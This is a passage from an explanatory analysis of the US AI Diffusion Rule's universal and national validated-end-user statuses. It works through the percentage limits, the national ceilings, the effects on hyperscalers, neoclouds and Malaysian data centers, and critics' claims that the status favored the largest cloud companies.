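
Time was the greater difficulty, because a newcomer that needed 18 months would have missed the January 2026 deadline even if it had started the day the rule came out. A credible plan would have helped it apply but would not have extended the deadline.

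### Whether any company applied

Companies could apply as soon as the rule appeared, and the government prepared to process shipments. On 29 January, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, announced two codes for the electronic system in which exporters declare shipments: C76 for universal status and C77 for national status. Exporters could not have used either code without an approved recipient.

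It is not publicly known whether any company applied for either status before BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025, and no holders have been identified. The lack of known holders is only moderate evidence that there were none, because applications were confidential and approved companies could use their approval letters before BIS listed them in the regulations.

Validated-end-user status could have been useful immediately in the Gulf states, where the 2023 controls already required licenses. It offered little before 15 May in countries such as India and Malaysia, where exports generally needed no license until then. Companies also had a reason to wait, since they knew the new administration might change the rule. In late January, Gibson Dunn noted that an executive order allowed the Commerce Department to postpone the rule, but the firm still advised clients to prepare because it expected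 much of the framework to survive.

The provisions on both statuses remained in the regulations after the decision not to enforce them. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal trade regulations, still included Supplement No. 10 in August 2026, three months before the formal repeal.

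## How the 7, 25 and 50 percent limits worked

Paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 limited the share of its own computing power that a company with Universal status could place in certain countries, rather than setting a fixed quota of chips. Each company's allowance therefore depended on how much computing power it already owned. A company with a million H100-equivalents could still place many chips in those countries, but for a company with ten thousand, the limits could be tighter than the rules for buyers with no status.

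### The three limits

Let $T$ be the total TPP of all the controlled chips a holder owned anywhere in the world, and $x_c$ the part of it in country $c$. Under the regulation's text in the Federal Register, the holder had to satisfy

$$\sum_{c\ \text{outside the top tier}} x_c \le 0.25\,T$$

$$x_c \le 0.07\,T \quad \text{for each country } c \text{ outside the top tier}$$

and, if its headquarters were in the United States,

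$$T - x_{\text{US}} \le 0.50\,T$$

A company with this status could have at most 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier of countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

The limits overlapped, so an American company's chips in Brazil counted toward all three. Three countries at 7 percent each add up to 21 percent, so a company could reach the 25 percent limit only by building in at least four countries outside the top tier. A company that wanted to build mainly in Malaysia would have reached the 7 percent limit long before the 25 percent limit.

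The 50 percent limit was the only one that restricted chips in allied countries, and it applied only to American companies. A Japanese company with universal status could have kept most of its chips in France and none in Japan. An American company that used the 50 and 25 percent limits in full would have had half its computing power in the United States, a quarter in other top-tier countries and a quarter in the middle tier. This restriction came with universal status. Without the status, an American company could have sent any number of chips to Norway or Japan under License Exception AIA.

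BIS did not explain the 50 percent figure in the rule's preamble. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), an analysis of American AI policy, inferred that the aim was to keep the United States at the center of training for the most advanced models. It also said that some of the rule's ratios and caps "defy market logic". The inference is plausible, but the 50 percent limit was imprecise for that purpose because it counted chips that run finished models as well as chips that train new ones. Paragraph 7 restricted training directly by barring holders from training the most advanced closed models outside the top tier without permission from BIS.

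BIS would have measured the 50 percent share on 1 February and 1 August, the dates of the reports on each company's worldwide stock of chips. The sentence that sets the other two limits contains no dates, so they apparently applied all year.

### What "owned" covered

The total included all chips above the strictest control threshold that the holder, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world. A chip made for a data center in Iowa, which needed no export license, therefore increased the company's allowance in Brazil. Chips that Google designs for itself also counted if they were above the threshold. Paragraph 6 did not exclude chips that a holder had installed before 2025 or had bought under an ordinary license or the small-order exception, so these apparently counted on both sides of the calculation.

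A cloud company still owned the chips it rented out, so every chip Microsoft bought for OpenAI's use in the United States would have raised the number Microsoft could place in Malaysia. OpenAI's own total would have stayed close to zero because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, it owns very little of the hardware it uses.

The limits did not mention leases, and on a plain reading "owned" left out chips that a company rented. Suppose a hyperscaler used a million H100-equivalents in the United States but rented 400,000 of them from neoclouds. Its total would have been 600,000, and it could have placed 7 percent of that, or 42,000, in one middle-tier country. If it had owned all million, it could have placed 70,000. Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed deals to rent computing power from cloud companies.

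Chips that the hyperscaler rented in Malaysia would have counted against their owner rather than against the hyperscaler's 7 percent there, and the owner would have needed its own authorization or license to receive them. The provisions on universal status did not define ownership, so a long lease with an option to buy could have caused disputes.

### Three companies of different sizes

The table applies the limits to American companies with 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, including those abroad.

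| | Owns 1,000,000 | Owns 100,000 | Owns 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum in one middle-tier country (7%) | 70,000 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Maximum outside the top tier (25%) | 250,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Maximum outside the United States (50%) | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

A company with a million chips could have put 7 percent of them, or 70,000, in a single middle-tier country. That was 40 percent more than the 49,900 that the country allocation allowed all ordinary buyers there over three years. The rule did not limit how many companies with universal status could operate in a country, so five companies of this size could together have placed 350,000 chips there.

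A company with 100,000 chips could have placed up to 7,000 in one country, enough for a sizable regional data center but only 14 percent of the country allocation.

Universal status could have been a handicap for the company with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would have limited the company to 700 in any one middle-tier country, while the small-order exception let any buyer bring in about 1,700 a year. But the exception's limit was worldwide, so a company of this size that wanted small sites in four countries could have placed 2,500 with universal status and only 1,700 in the first year without it. The exception would have allowed a total of 3,400 by the second year and 5,100 by the third. A company with universal status could not have used the exception to exceed its percentage limits, because they applied to everything it owned.

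The size at which universal status and the small-order exception allowed the same number of chips in one country follows from dividing by 7 percent:

$$\frac{1{,}699}{0.07} \approx 24{,}300$$

The same division gives the size at which one company's allowance equaled a whole country allocation:

$$\frac{49{,}900}{0.07} \approx 713{,}000$$

Rounding the allocation to 50,000 gives the slightly higher figure of 714,000.

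The figure of 24,300 makes universal status look more useful than it was because it counts only one year of small orders. Over the three years to 2027, a buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100-equivalents under the exception. A universal holder needed about 73,000 in total to place that many in one country.

### Three chips at home for every chip abroad

The percentages applied to a total that included the chips abroad, so each new chip in Brazil also raised the total slightly. If $M$ is the computing power outside the top tier and $I$ the computing power inside it, the 25 percent limit becomes

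$$M \le 0.25\,(M + I) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I \ge 3M$$

A company at the 25 percent limit therefore had to install three chips in the top tier for each additional chip outside it. If the company was American and also at the 50 percent limit, two of those three had to be in the United States. A company at the 7 percent limit in a single middle-tier country had to install about 13.3 chips elsewhere in the world for each chip it added there (93 divided by 7).

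These ratios could be expensive to meet. At the $25,000 per H100 that Harithas assumed, a company at the 25 percent limit that wanted 10,000 more chips in the middle tier would have had to spend $250 million on them and another $750 million on 30,000 chips in the top tier. The limit added no cost for a company that already planned to buy those 30,000 chips. The hyperscalers were mostly in that position because they were expanding quickly in the United States, but a company whose main market was in Southeast Asia or Latin America would have had to buy top-tier chips it hadn't planned to buy.

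Growth at home also raised the allowance abroad. If the company with a million H100-equivalents had doubled its holdings each year, its limit in one country would have risen from 70,000 to 280,000 in two years, while the country allocation would have stayed at 49,900 until the end of 2027. Because the limits were measured in TPP, replacing old chips with more powerful ones also counted as growth. Scrapping old chips at home without replacing them lowered the allowance, and could have pushed a company over a limit even if it had sent no more chips abroad.

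### The national-status ceilings

The ceilings for national status were absolute amounts that rose over time. The figures in AGORA's copy of the regulation are all multiples of 15,825 TPP, which suggests that BIS chose round numbers of H100s and then converted them. The last column shows the worldwide computing power at which a universal holder's 7 percent limit equaled the ceiling.

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | H100-equivalents | Total needed for 7% to match |
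|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st quarter | 633 million | 40,000 | 571,000 |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | 949.5 million | 60,000 | 857,000 |
| 2025, 3rd quarter | 1,266 million | 80,000 | 1.14 million |
| 2025, 4th quarter | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 1.43 million |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 1.71 million |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | 2,690.25 million | 170,000 | 2.43 million |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 3,481.5 million | 220,000 | 3.14 million |
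| 2026, 4th quarter | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 3.86 million |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 4.57 million |

Each ceiling covered all the chips a company had in the country, not just those it bought that quarter. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 in early 2026. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

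BIS said in the preamble that it had studied how large a cluster the most advanced models would require and how fast that size would grow. It set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier. The ceiling of 100,000 for late 2025 therefore implies that BIS thought a leading developer had needed about that many chips a year earlier. If BIS's forecast was right, a company could hardly have caught up with the frontier even by putting all its permitted chips in one cluster. The percentage limits were not tied to the frontier, so a large enough universal holder could have exceeded the size that BIS considered safe for a national holder.

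In 2027 a company with national status could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country. Universal status let a company place up to 7 percent of its total in one country, which came to more than 320,000 only if the company owned over about 4.6 million, and few companies were that large. An Indian cloud company with national status could have installed all 320,000 in India without owning chips anywhere else. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in India under universal status, or 320,000 if it had applied for national status instead.

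National status also had no overall limit like the 25 percent cap. A company with approvals in four middle-tier countries could in principle have had 1.28 million H100-equivalents across them in 2027. The regulation did not say whether a company could hold both statuses, but the percentage limits would have applied to all its chips, so it could not have used national status to exceed 7 percent in Malaysia while keeping universal status elsewhere.

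For most eligible companies, the advantage of universal status was largely procedural. Faster, simpler approval could matter more than a high limit, because a company needed approval before it could use any of the 320,000.

The very largest companies also had a numerical advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With that many, Google could have placed 350,000 in one middle-tier country, compared with a national ceiling of 100,000 at the time and 320,000 in 2027. It could have placed up to 1.25 million across all countries outside the top tier.

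For the other hyperscalers, the 7 percent limit was closer to the national ceiling. If the five together had 71 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had about 9.2 million, or an average of 2.3 million each. Seven percent of that average is about 160,000, which was also above the national ceiling for late 2025 but only half the ceiling for 2027. The average company would have had to double its holdings in about a year for its 7 percent limit to match the 2027 ceiling. These figures are rough because the four companies differ a good deal in size and Epoch AI does not include the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though it believes there are far fewer of them than of Google's and Amazon's.

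The national ceiling was to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, so a company with universal status whose 7 percent allowance matched the ceiling at the start would have had to grow eightfold for its allowance to still match in 2027. The ceiling was to stay flat during 2027, while universal allowances would have kept growing with the companies.

### What the cloud companies had planned abroad

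Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, compared the limits with a data center database from their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They expected all the major American hyperscalers to keep well over half of their computing power in the United States for the next few years. The same companies were safely above 75 percent in the top tier as a whole. On these forecasts, the 25 and 50 percent limits would have changed little for the companies most likely to get universal status.

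Patel and colleagues reported that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it right up to the 7 percent limit, and that Oracle was far over the limits. In the same analysis, they called it highly unlikely that the 7 or 25 percent limit would become a problem for American hyperscalers, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about Microsoft. Perhaps they meant the group as a whole and treated Malaysia as an exception. These were an outside firm's forecasts rather than company disclosures, and BIS dropped enforcement before any company had to report its shares.

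A company over the 7 percent limit could have complied in several ways. Suppose it owned a million H100-equivalents and had 100,000 of them in Malaysia, 30,000 too many. It could have moved 30,000 to another country where it had room under the limits. To keep all 100,000 in Malaysia, it could have bought 429,000 more and installed them elsewhere, raising its total to about 1.43 million. It could also have given up universal status and applied for national status in Malaysia, where the ceiling was due to reach 100,000 in the last quarter of 2025. It would then have needed a separate application for every other middle-tier country where it wanted to exceed the ordinary limits.

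The 7 percent limit could also fall far short of what developers were building, as in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity due there within a few years, and thought that only AI could explain so much in one place. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 3 gigawatts could run about 2.1 million of them. To fill all of that capacity while staying within 7 percent, universal holders would have needed about 31 million H100-equivalents worldwide, 1.5 times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Seven companies with national status could have filled the same capacity in 2027.

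## How the rule steered foreign buyers to the large cloud companies

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies in middle-tier countries could still own AI chips, but for large orders, renting from an approved top-tier company was more predictable. Harithas expected the rule to steer these countries toward American hyperscalers and top-tier neoclouds as their default source of advanced computing. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), US officials had a similar aim and wanted American cloud providers to act as "gatekeepers" for access to AI.

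### A buyer of 30,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company based in a middle-tier country wants the computing power of 30,000 H100s. The order comes to about 475 million TPP, nearly 18 times the annual limit of the small-order exception. At $25,000 each the chips would cost $750 million, and they would draw about 42 megawatts. The company had four main options:

| Option | Delay | Main uncertainty | Owner of the chips |
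|---|---|---|---|
| License under the country allocation | Nominally up to 90 days | Whether the allocation has room | The buyer |
| National status | No deadline | Extra conditions and agreements between governments | The buyer |
| Local data center of a company with universal status | 180 days' notice for a new site | Room under the provider's 7 percent limit | Usually the provider |
| Renting in a top-tier country | None under the rule | Price, available capacity and local data laws | The provider or another top-tier company |

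BIS would have presumed approval of the license, but this one order would have taken 60 percent of the country's three-year allocation, leaving too little for a second order of the same size. The company also needed a purchase order before it could apply, though under the Federal Register text the contract could depend on approval. Existing regulations gave US agencies 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, not counting time spent waiting for information or for assurances from a foreign government. Harithas expected governments to ensure that national projects got the chips first, so a private company might have lost its place to a state-backed one.

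Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia already needed a license, and the rule added the small-order exception. Buyers in India and Malaysia had not needed one before, so for them the license requirement only added a restriction.

National status would have covered all 30,000 chips at once without using any of the country allocation, because its ceiling started at 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. But the process for obtaining the status had no deadline and open-ended conditions, so the company could not tell a bank when the chips would arrive.

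Harithas argued that this uncertainty would push local data center owners toward the hyperscalers. Owners borrow heavily to build and need paying customers soon after opening. An owner who borrows $500 million at 8 percent, for example, owes about $3.3 million in interest each month, even without customers. An owner waiting for national status could avoid that loss by leasing the building to a company with universal status. The local company would then collect rent, while the hyperscaler would own the chips and sell the computing power.

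Harithas overstated the hyperscaler's advantage by assuming that it could install chips immediately. The hyperscaler had to notify BIS of a new site 180 days before the first shipment, so its advantage was knowing how long the wait would be. In the example, a six-month wait would cost the owner $20 million in interest unless the tenant paid rent in the meantime.

A cloud provider also could not place more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. To place 30,000 H100-equivalents in one such country, it had to own about 429,000 worldwide. A provider with a million could have served two customers of that size in the same country, but not a third. Only a few companies were large enough, so a buyer who wanted to rent chips close to home would have had few providers to choose from.

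Renting chips in a top-tier country avoided all of these limits. A company in Kuala Lumpur could rent chips in Sydney, about 6,600 kilometers away. A signal through optical fiber takes at least 66 milliseconds to make the round trip, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. The delay matters more for applications that need an instant response, and laws that require health or banking records to stay in the country can rule out renting abroad.

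The buyer gave up ownership in both rental options. Renting 30,000 H100s around the clock would cost about $526 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, compared with $750 million to buy them. An owner also pays for power, buildings and staff, so renting can cost less for a short project. Over several years, however, the customer's rent would cover the price of the chips, but the customer would have nothing to resell, and the provider would decide when to replace them.

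### Limits on training and inference

Renting was a good substitute for some uses but not all. Under paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10, companies with either status needed BIS's permission to train closed models above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations if the data center was outside the top tier or if they were renting the chips to a company headquartered outside it.

An American developer therefore could not have trained such a model in a hyperscaler's data center in Brazil. An Israeli developer could not have rented a hyperscaler's chips anywhere to train one, because Israel was in the middle tier. As worded, the paragraph barred this even in data centers in Virginia, so a cloud company that took universal status also accepted a restriction on its business inside the United States.

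Cloud companies without either status faced looser rules at home. They could rent chips in the United States to a foreign developer, though the control on model weights still applied if the developer took the finished model abroad. BIS also warned them in the Federal Register that the American subsidiary of a parent company outside the top tier might pass model weights to its parent, and that the cloud company could be liable for helping.

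The prohibition did not cover most other work. Customers could train smaller models, run finished ones (inference) and use models through a provider's interface. BIS wrote that it would restrict inference only if it imposed equivalent limits on computing resources in the United States. Status holders could also fine-tune a model above the threshold (train it further for a particular purpose) with up to 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. This allowance was generous. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it came to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while Harithas put the whole of GPT-4's training at around 10<sup>25</sup>.

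At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. The buyer in the example would have reached the threshold after about 98 days of continuous training. The prohibition covered training a model "in whole or in part", so the buyer could not have avoided it by dividing the work between two cloud companies. But each company would have seen only its own share and might not have known that the total exceeded the limit.

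The rule did not control published model weights, but Harithas pointed out that a middle-tier developer could not prove before training that it would publish the weights afterwards. A cautious cloud company might have refused the job to avoid liability.

A buyer that owned chips under an ordinary license would have had more freedom. Supplement No. 10 applied only to companies with universal or national status, so the buyer could have trained a model above the threshold on its own chips unless BIS had added a similar condition to the license. The weights would still have been under US export controls, so the buyer would have needed permission to send them to anyone else. BIS seems to have relied on the size of the country allocation to make such a project unlikely.

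The control on model weights gave top-tier cloud companies a further advantage, because they could serve the most advanced closed models to local customers from their own data centers in middle-tier countries. A local competitor with national status could own the same chips but would mostly have been limited to published models and smaller closed ones. The Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that no existing model met the control's threshold, so local competitors would have faced this disadvantage only as developers released larger closed models.

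### The security case for a few large operators

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the policy aimed to avoid moving critical technology offshore and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". The first aim favored keeping chips in the United States, and the second favored selling computing power everywhere. Large American cloud companies could serve both aims because they could sell computing power abroad while keeping most of their chips at home and owning the ones they placed overseas.

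BIS argued in the Federal Register that sending advanced chips or models to any foreign country adds some risk of theft or diversion, even if the country is an ally and the recipient has passed a review. A theft of model weights could be irreversible, because the thief can copy them and send them anywhere. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips working for months, so a government can control where the largest clusters and the most sensitive weights are, and let people elsewhere use the models over a network. BIS added that delaying the technology's spread would give developers time to study the risks of each generation of models and prepare safeguards.

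BIS gave two reasons for not keeping all clusters and models in the United States. American developers might need large clusters and copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and companies elsewhere might find uses for AI that American companies would miss.

The government's experience with individual licenses also shaped the design. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials worried that Chinese institutions were using cloud services abroad or building data centers through shell companies. After the 2023 controls, the Emirati technology company G42 spent months negotiating for Nvidia chips. It divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Officials considered the outcome a success but the process too slow to repeat for every country and company. Universal status would let the government check a few large operators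 once and then rely on them to check their customers. National status would give trusted local companies the same role.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues had made a more general case for this approach, arguing that cloud companies could protect AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. A government that deals only with the chips' buyers can do little of this once the chips are delivered.

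The argument for favoring hyperscalers is strongest on smuggling. A hyperscaler earns money by keeping its chips busy for years, so it has little reason to resell them secretly. Reselling them would also risk its access to dozens of countries for a small profit in one. A small trading company has much less to lose because it can close and reopen under another name.

The case for favoring large cloud companies is weaker on security against hackers. These companies employ more security staff than almost any local competitor, but they are also more attractive targets. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials, and a federal review board later concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion. Concentrating advanced models with a few operators reduces the number of places to defend but makes each failure more serious.

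The rule also restricted remote access less than talk of gatekeepers implied. Universal holders could not transfer chips to Chinese companies, train the most advanced closed models for them, or serve Chinese military and intelligence bodies. As Supplement No. 10 was worded, they could still rent chips to an ordinary Chinese company for inference or for training smaller models. They did not have to give BIS a customer list, so the government would have known where a hyperscaler's chips were but would not routinely have known who was using them.

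### Commercial incentives and lasting dependence

Harithas raised a more basic objection to relying on cloud companies, which is that they follow economic logic rather than national security priorities. They build where power is cheap, permits are easy to get and governments offer incentives, and some of those places have close ties to China.

This is a good reason not to trust the companies unconditionally, and BIS did not. The percentage limits, the ban on certain training and the twice-yearly reports all restricted what a company might otherwise have found profitable. These measures would have worked best for tracking where chips were, because inspectors can count them. How customers used the chips was harder to check. BIS would have depended mainly on the cloud companies to notice and report suspicious customers, even though a company loses revenue when it turns one away.

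The policy also assumed that foreign customers would keep depending on American infrastructure. Rhodium Group inferred that one aim of the rule was to establish this dependence before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. It saw good reasons to expect success at first, since American companies led in chips, software and cloud services, and few governments were willing to wait years for a domestic industry. Even France's plan for €109 billion of private AI investment, announced in February 2025 as a step toward independence, would rely on Nvidia and American hyperscalers.

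Rhodium Group doubted that the advantage would last. It noted that the percentage limits restricted the companies that were supposed to spread American infrastructure. It also expected foreign governments to resist if they came to believe that every country had a right to computing power. Some might bring competition cases against the status because it appeared to protect American incumbents. Critics in the United States made the same complaint.

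The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect, strengthened these doubts. Its developer published the weights, so companies anywhere could run a strong reasoning model without an American supplier's permission, but they still needed chips. Rhodium Group itself expected cheap reasoning models to increase demand for computing power, because such models perform better when they spend more time on a problem. DeepSeek therefore threatened dependence on American models much more than on American data centers. It also made inference, which the rule left open, a larger share of the computing customers wanted to rent.

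Harithas thought that switching costs would keep customers with their cloud providers for some time. A company that leaves a provider has to move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild its applications. He also listed CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, as an attraction of the large cloud companies. But CUDA runs equally well on Nvidia chips owned by a local company, so it ties customers to Nvidia rather than to a large cloud company. If many middle-tier companies had obtained national status, customers could have remained dependent on American chips while becoming less dependent on American cloud companies.

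In the longer term, Harithas expected middle-tier countries to look for alternatives to US chips. They might cooperate on simpler chips for particular industrial tasks, which would not need to match Nvidia's best products. He thought the arrangement would last only while compliance cost less than switching, alternatives remained inefficient and China progressed more slowly than Washington expected. These conditions are plausible, but he did not estimate how long they would hold. The cost of designing and manufacturing even a modest AI chip suggests they would hold for longer than the three years covered by BIS's caps.

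### What the rule would have changed in Malaysia

Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer more than any other country. Using SemiAnalysis data, he projected that its data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. The country was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity would be suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips, with enough power and cooling for up to 130 kilowatts per rack.

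The country allocation of 49,900 H100s would have filled little of this space. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips draw about 70 megawatts, or 2 percent of the planned total and 4 percent of the part suited to advanced AI chips. Doubling the allocation would have raised the latter share to 8 percent. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same allocation measured in TPP would have filled even less. Nearly all of the AI capacity would have needed a tenant with universal or national status, or chips that had arrived before the compliance deadline.

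The effect depended on who planned to use each site. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was the most sensitive case. Harithas expected it to lease 628 megawatts by 2027, about 18 percent of the projected total. That figure overlaps with the 415 megawatts that DayOne, a data center company split off from China's GDS, was adding by 2026, because much of DayOne's new capacity was for ByteDance.

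Under the 2023 controls, ByteDance could hardly buy advanced chips, but it could rent chips that another company had imported into Malaysia. The new rule would have reduced this supply by counting such imports against the country allocation unless the importer obtained privileged status. DayOne's Chinese origins would probably have made it hard for the company to pass the ownership test for national status. ByteDance might then have tried to rent from a hyperscaler in Malaysia, which the rule would have allowed for inference and smaller models.

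YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and offer AI services. At $25,000 per chip, that would have bought at most 172,000 H100s, more than three times the country allocation. The actual number would have been smaller because the money also had to cover buildings and other equipment. Under national status, the ceiling was due to reach 220,000 in the third quarter of 2026, enough for even the full 172,000. YTL's plan to own a large amount of computing power therefore depended on a decision by BIS and probably on an arrangement between Malaysia and the United States.

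Oracle could have applied for universal status, but Harithas thought its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take it over the 7 percent limit on the share of its chips in any one country. If half the money went on chips, Oracle would have had 130,000 H100s in Malaysia and would have needed about 1.9 million worldwide to stay within the limit.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five American hyperscalers together owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Had all five held universal status and used their full 7 percent allowances in Malaysia, they could have placed nearly a million there. These would have drawn about 1.4 gigawatts, or about four fifths of the capacity that Harithas considered suitable for advanced AI chips. That total is an upper bound, since Meta doesn't rent out computing power and none of the five was likely to use its whole allowance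 in Malaysia. Even a quarter of it would have been five times the country allocation.

In India, the rule's effect depended heavily on who the tenant was. The country had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, nearly as much as Malaysia, but Harithas expected its existing ties to American hyperscalers to soften the effect. Independently owned projects were most at risk, such as the 3-gigawatt campus that Reliance Industries planned in Gujarat.

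Some of Malaysia's lost demand would probably have moved to Australia, which was in the top tier and also had about 3 gigawatts planned. Australia's largest data center companies, AirTrunk, NextDC and CDC, build mainly for hyperscalers, which install their own chips and rent them out. A Malaysian customer could have rented computing power in Australia without using any of Malaysia's allocation. For an American provider with universal status, the Australian chips would have counted only toward the 50 percent limit.

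## Whether the status favored the largest companies

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule accused BIS of handing the foreign market for computing power to a few American companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, wrote in a comment on the rule that universal status appeared "designed to create a global oligopoly" of large cloud providers at the expense of smaller American ones. Patel and colleagues wrote that the rule was effectively "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google".

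Regulatory capture means that companies have gained enough influence over their regulator to shape its rules for their own benefit. But a rule can also strengthen large companies as a side effect of a policy with some other purpose. The argument that universal status would have entrenched the largest companies, whatever BIS wanted, depends on four premises:

- The status was worth having.
- Large companies could meet its conditions more cheaply than small ones.
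- A holder's allowances abroad grew with its size.
- Companies without the status would have lost foreign business to those with it.

### Who SemiAnalysis expected to gain and lose

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made the most detailed early forecast of the rule's effect on the industry. They estimated that AI chip purchases would account for more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in middle-tier countries by 2027, though they did not think the rule threatened all of it.

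They also thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments by much. American hyperscalers would take over some of the planned foreign capacity, and other projects would move to the United States or its partners. On this view, the rule would have changed who owned the chips more than how many there were. Their expectations for each group were:

| Group | Expected effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
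| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Gain | Likely to get universal status and mostly within its limits |
| Oracle | The heaviest loss | Far over the percentage limits |
| The largest neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, G42 and Nebius | Little change | Could expand in the top tier and get licenses elsewhere |
| Other neoclouds from middle-tier countries | Loss | Limits on the chips they could import |
| Owners of data center buildings in middle-tier countries | At risk | Fewer tenants able to bring in chips |

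In this forecast, a company's home country and the location of its planned data centers therefore mattered at least as much as its size. Patel and colleagues expected the rule to leave CoreWeave unaffected, even though it is much smaller than Microsoft, and to hurt Oracle, a hyperscaler, the most.

Patel and colleagues assumed applying for universal status would be quick and easy for the hyperscalers, although they noted that four government departments had to agree. They also assumed the big neoclouds would get licenses for middle-tier countries. BIS dropped the rule before anyone could test either assumption.

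The hyperscalers would also have needed room under the percentage limits to take over foreign projects, and a rough calculation suggests that they would have had enough. Patel and colleagues projected 5 gigawatts of AI capacity in the middle tier in 2027, which could run about 3.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had held the status, the 25 percent limit would have let them place 3.5 million of these in the middle tier, enough to fill nearly all the projected capacity without buying more chips. The 7 percent limit would have stopped them earlier in countries such as Malaysia, where much of the capacity was concentrated. They would also have needed a larger allowance to fill the sites with newer chips, which do more work per watt.

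### The value of the status

Universal status was valuable to a company that wanted large clusters in several middle-tier countries, because a single approval let it avoid the country allocations.

The status would have done little for a company with no plans to expand into countries outside the top tier, such as India or Brazil. CoreWeave (2025) told the Senate that it had more than 250,000 AI chips in 32 data centers in the United States and Europe at the end of 2024. As long as the European sites were in top-tier countries, CoreWeave could have kept supplying them under License Exception AIA without the status.

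Companies could also deploy chips in those countries without universal status. National status usually allowed more chips in one country than universal status did, and an American neocloud could apply for ordinary licenses. These alternatives made universal status less valuable, but they were slower and less certain.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that a single hyperscaler could use up a country's entire allocation, leaving nothing for other providers. It expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cluster costing about $1 billion would exhaust a country's allocation.

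But this could happen only if the hyperscaler did not have universal status. Chips bought under the status did not count toward the allocation, so a hyperscaler with the status would have left the whole allocation to others, which in this respect would have helped local cloud companies. The purchase-order requirement would also have made it expensive to block a competitor.

### The cost of the conditions

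Some conditions cost about the same to meet whether a company had ten thousand chips or a million. Every applicant had to document its security controls, examine its suppliers and report its ties to China. A large company could spread these costs over more chips, and the hyperscalers that sold cloud services to the US government had already done part of this work.

Other costs, such as guards, alarms, staff vetting and the annual assessment, applied to each building, so the cost per chip depended on how a company distributed its chips. If bringing one site up to the standard cost $2 million, a company with 10,000 chips at a single site would pay $200 per chip. If it divided the same chips among 50 sites, it would pay $10,000 per chip, or 40 percent of the $25,000 price of an H100.

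Oracle's complaints fit this pattern. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, published the first of two long attacks on the rule a week before its release, when he had seen only a draft. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, asked what would happen to banks that run cloud systems in their own data centers, and to clouds that companies build for foreign governments. He wrote that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet FedRAMP High and had no reason to. Oracle had been through the FedRAMP process, which he described as "not for the faint of heart". That experience would have reduced the paperwork but not the cost of rebuilding many small sites.

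In his second post, *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) argued that no data center outside the United States could meet the FedRAMP High standard, because one of its controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. If BIS had insisted on that control, universal status would have been useless for building abroad, which BIS cannot have intended. Supplement No. 10 required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High and certified in a way appropriate to the conditions, so BIS could probably have waived the location requirement. But this was not explicit in the text, and applicants would have had to spend money before knowing whether BIS would do so.

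Uncertainty about approval was itself a burden, especially for companies that were less sure of getting it. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a company might keep buying chips while it waited for a decision. If BIS then refused the application, those purchases could already have used up the company's small-order limit or much of the country's allocation. Microsoft could take that risk more comfortably than a newcomer.

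### Allowances that grew with the company

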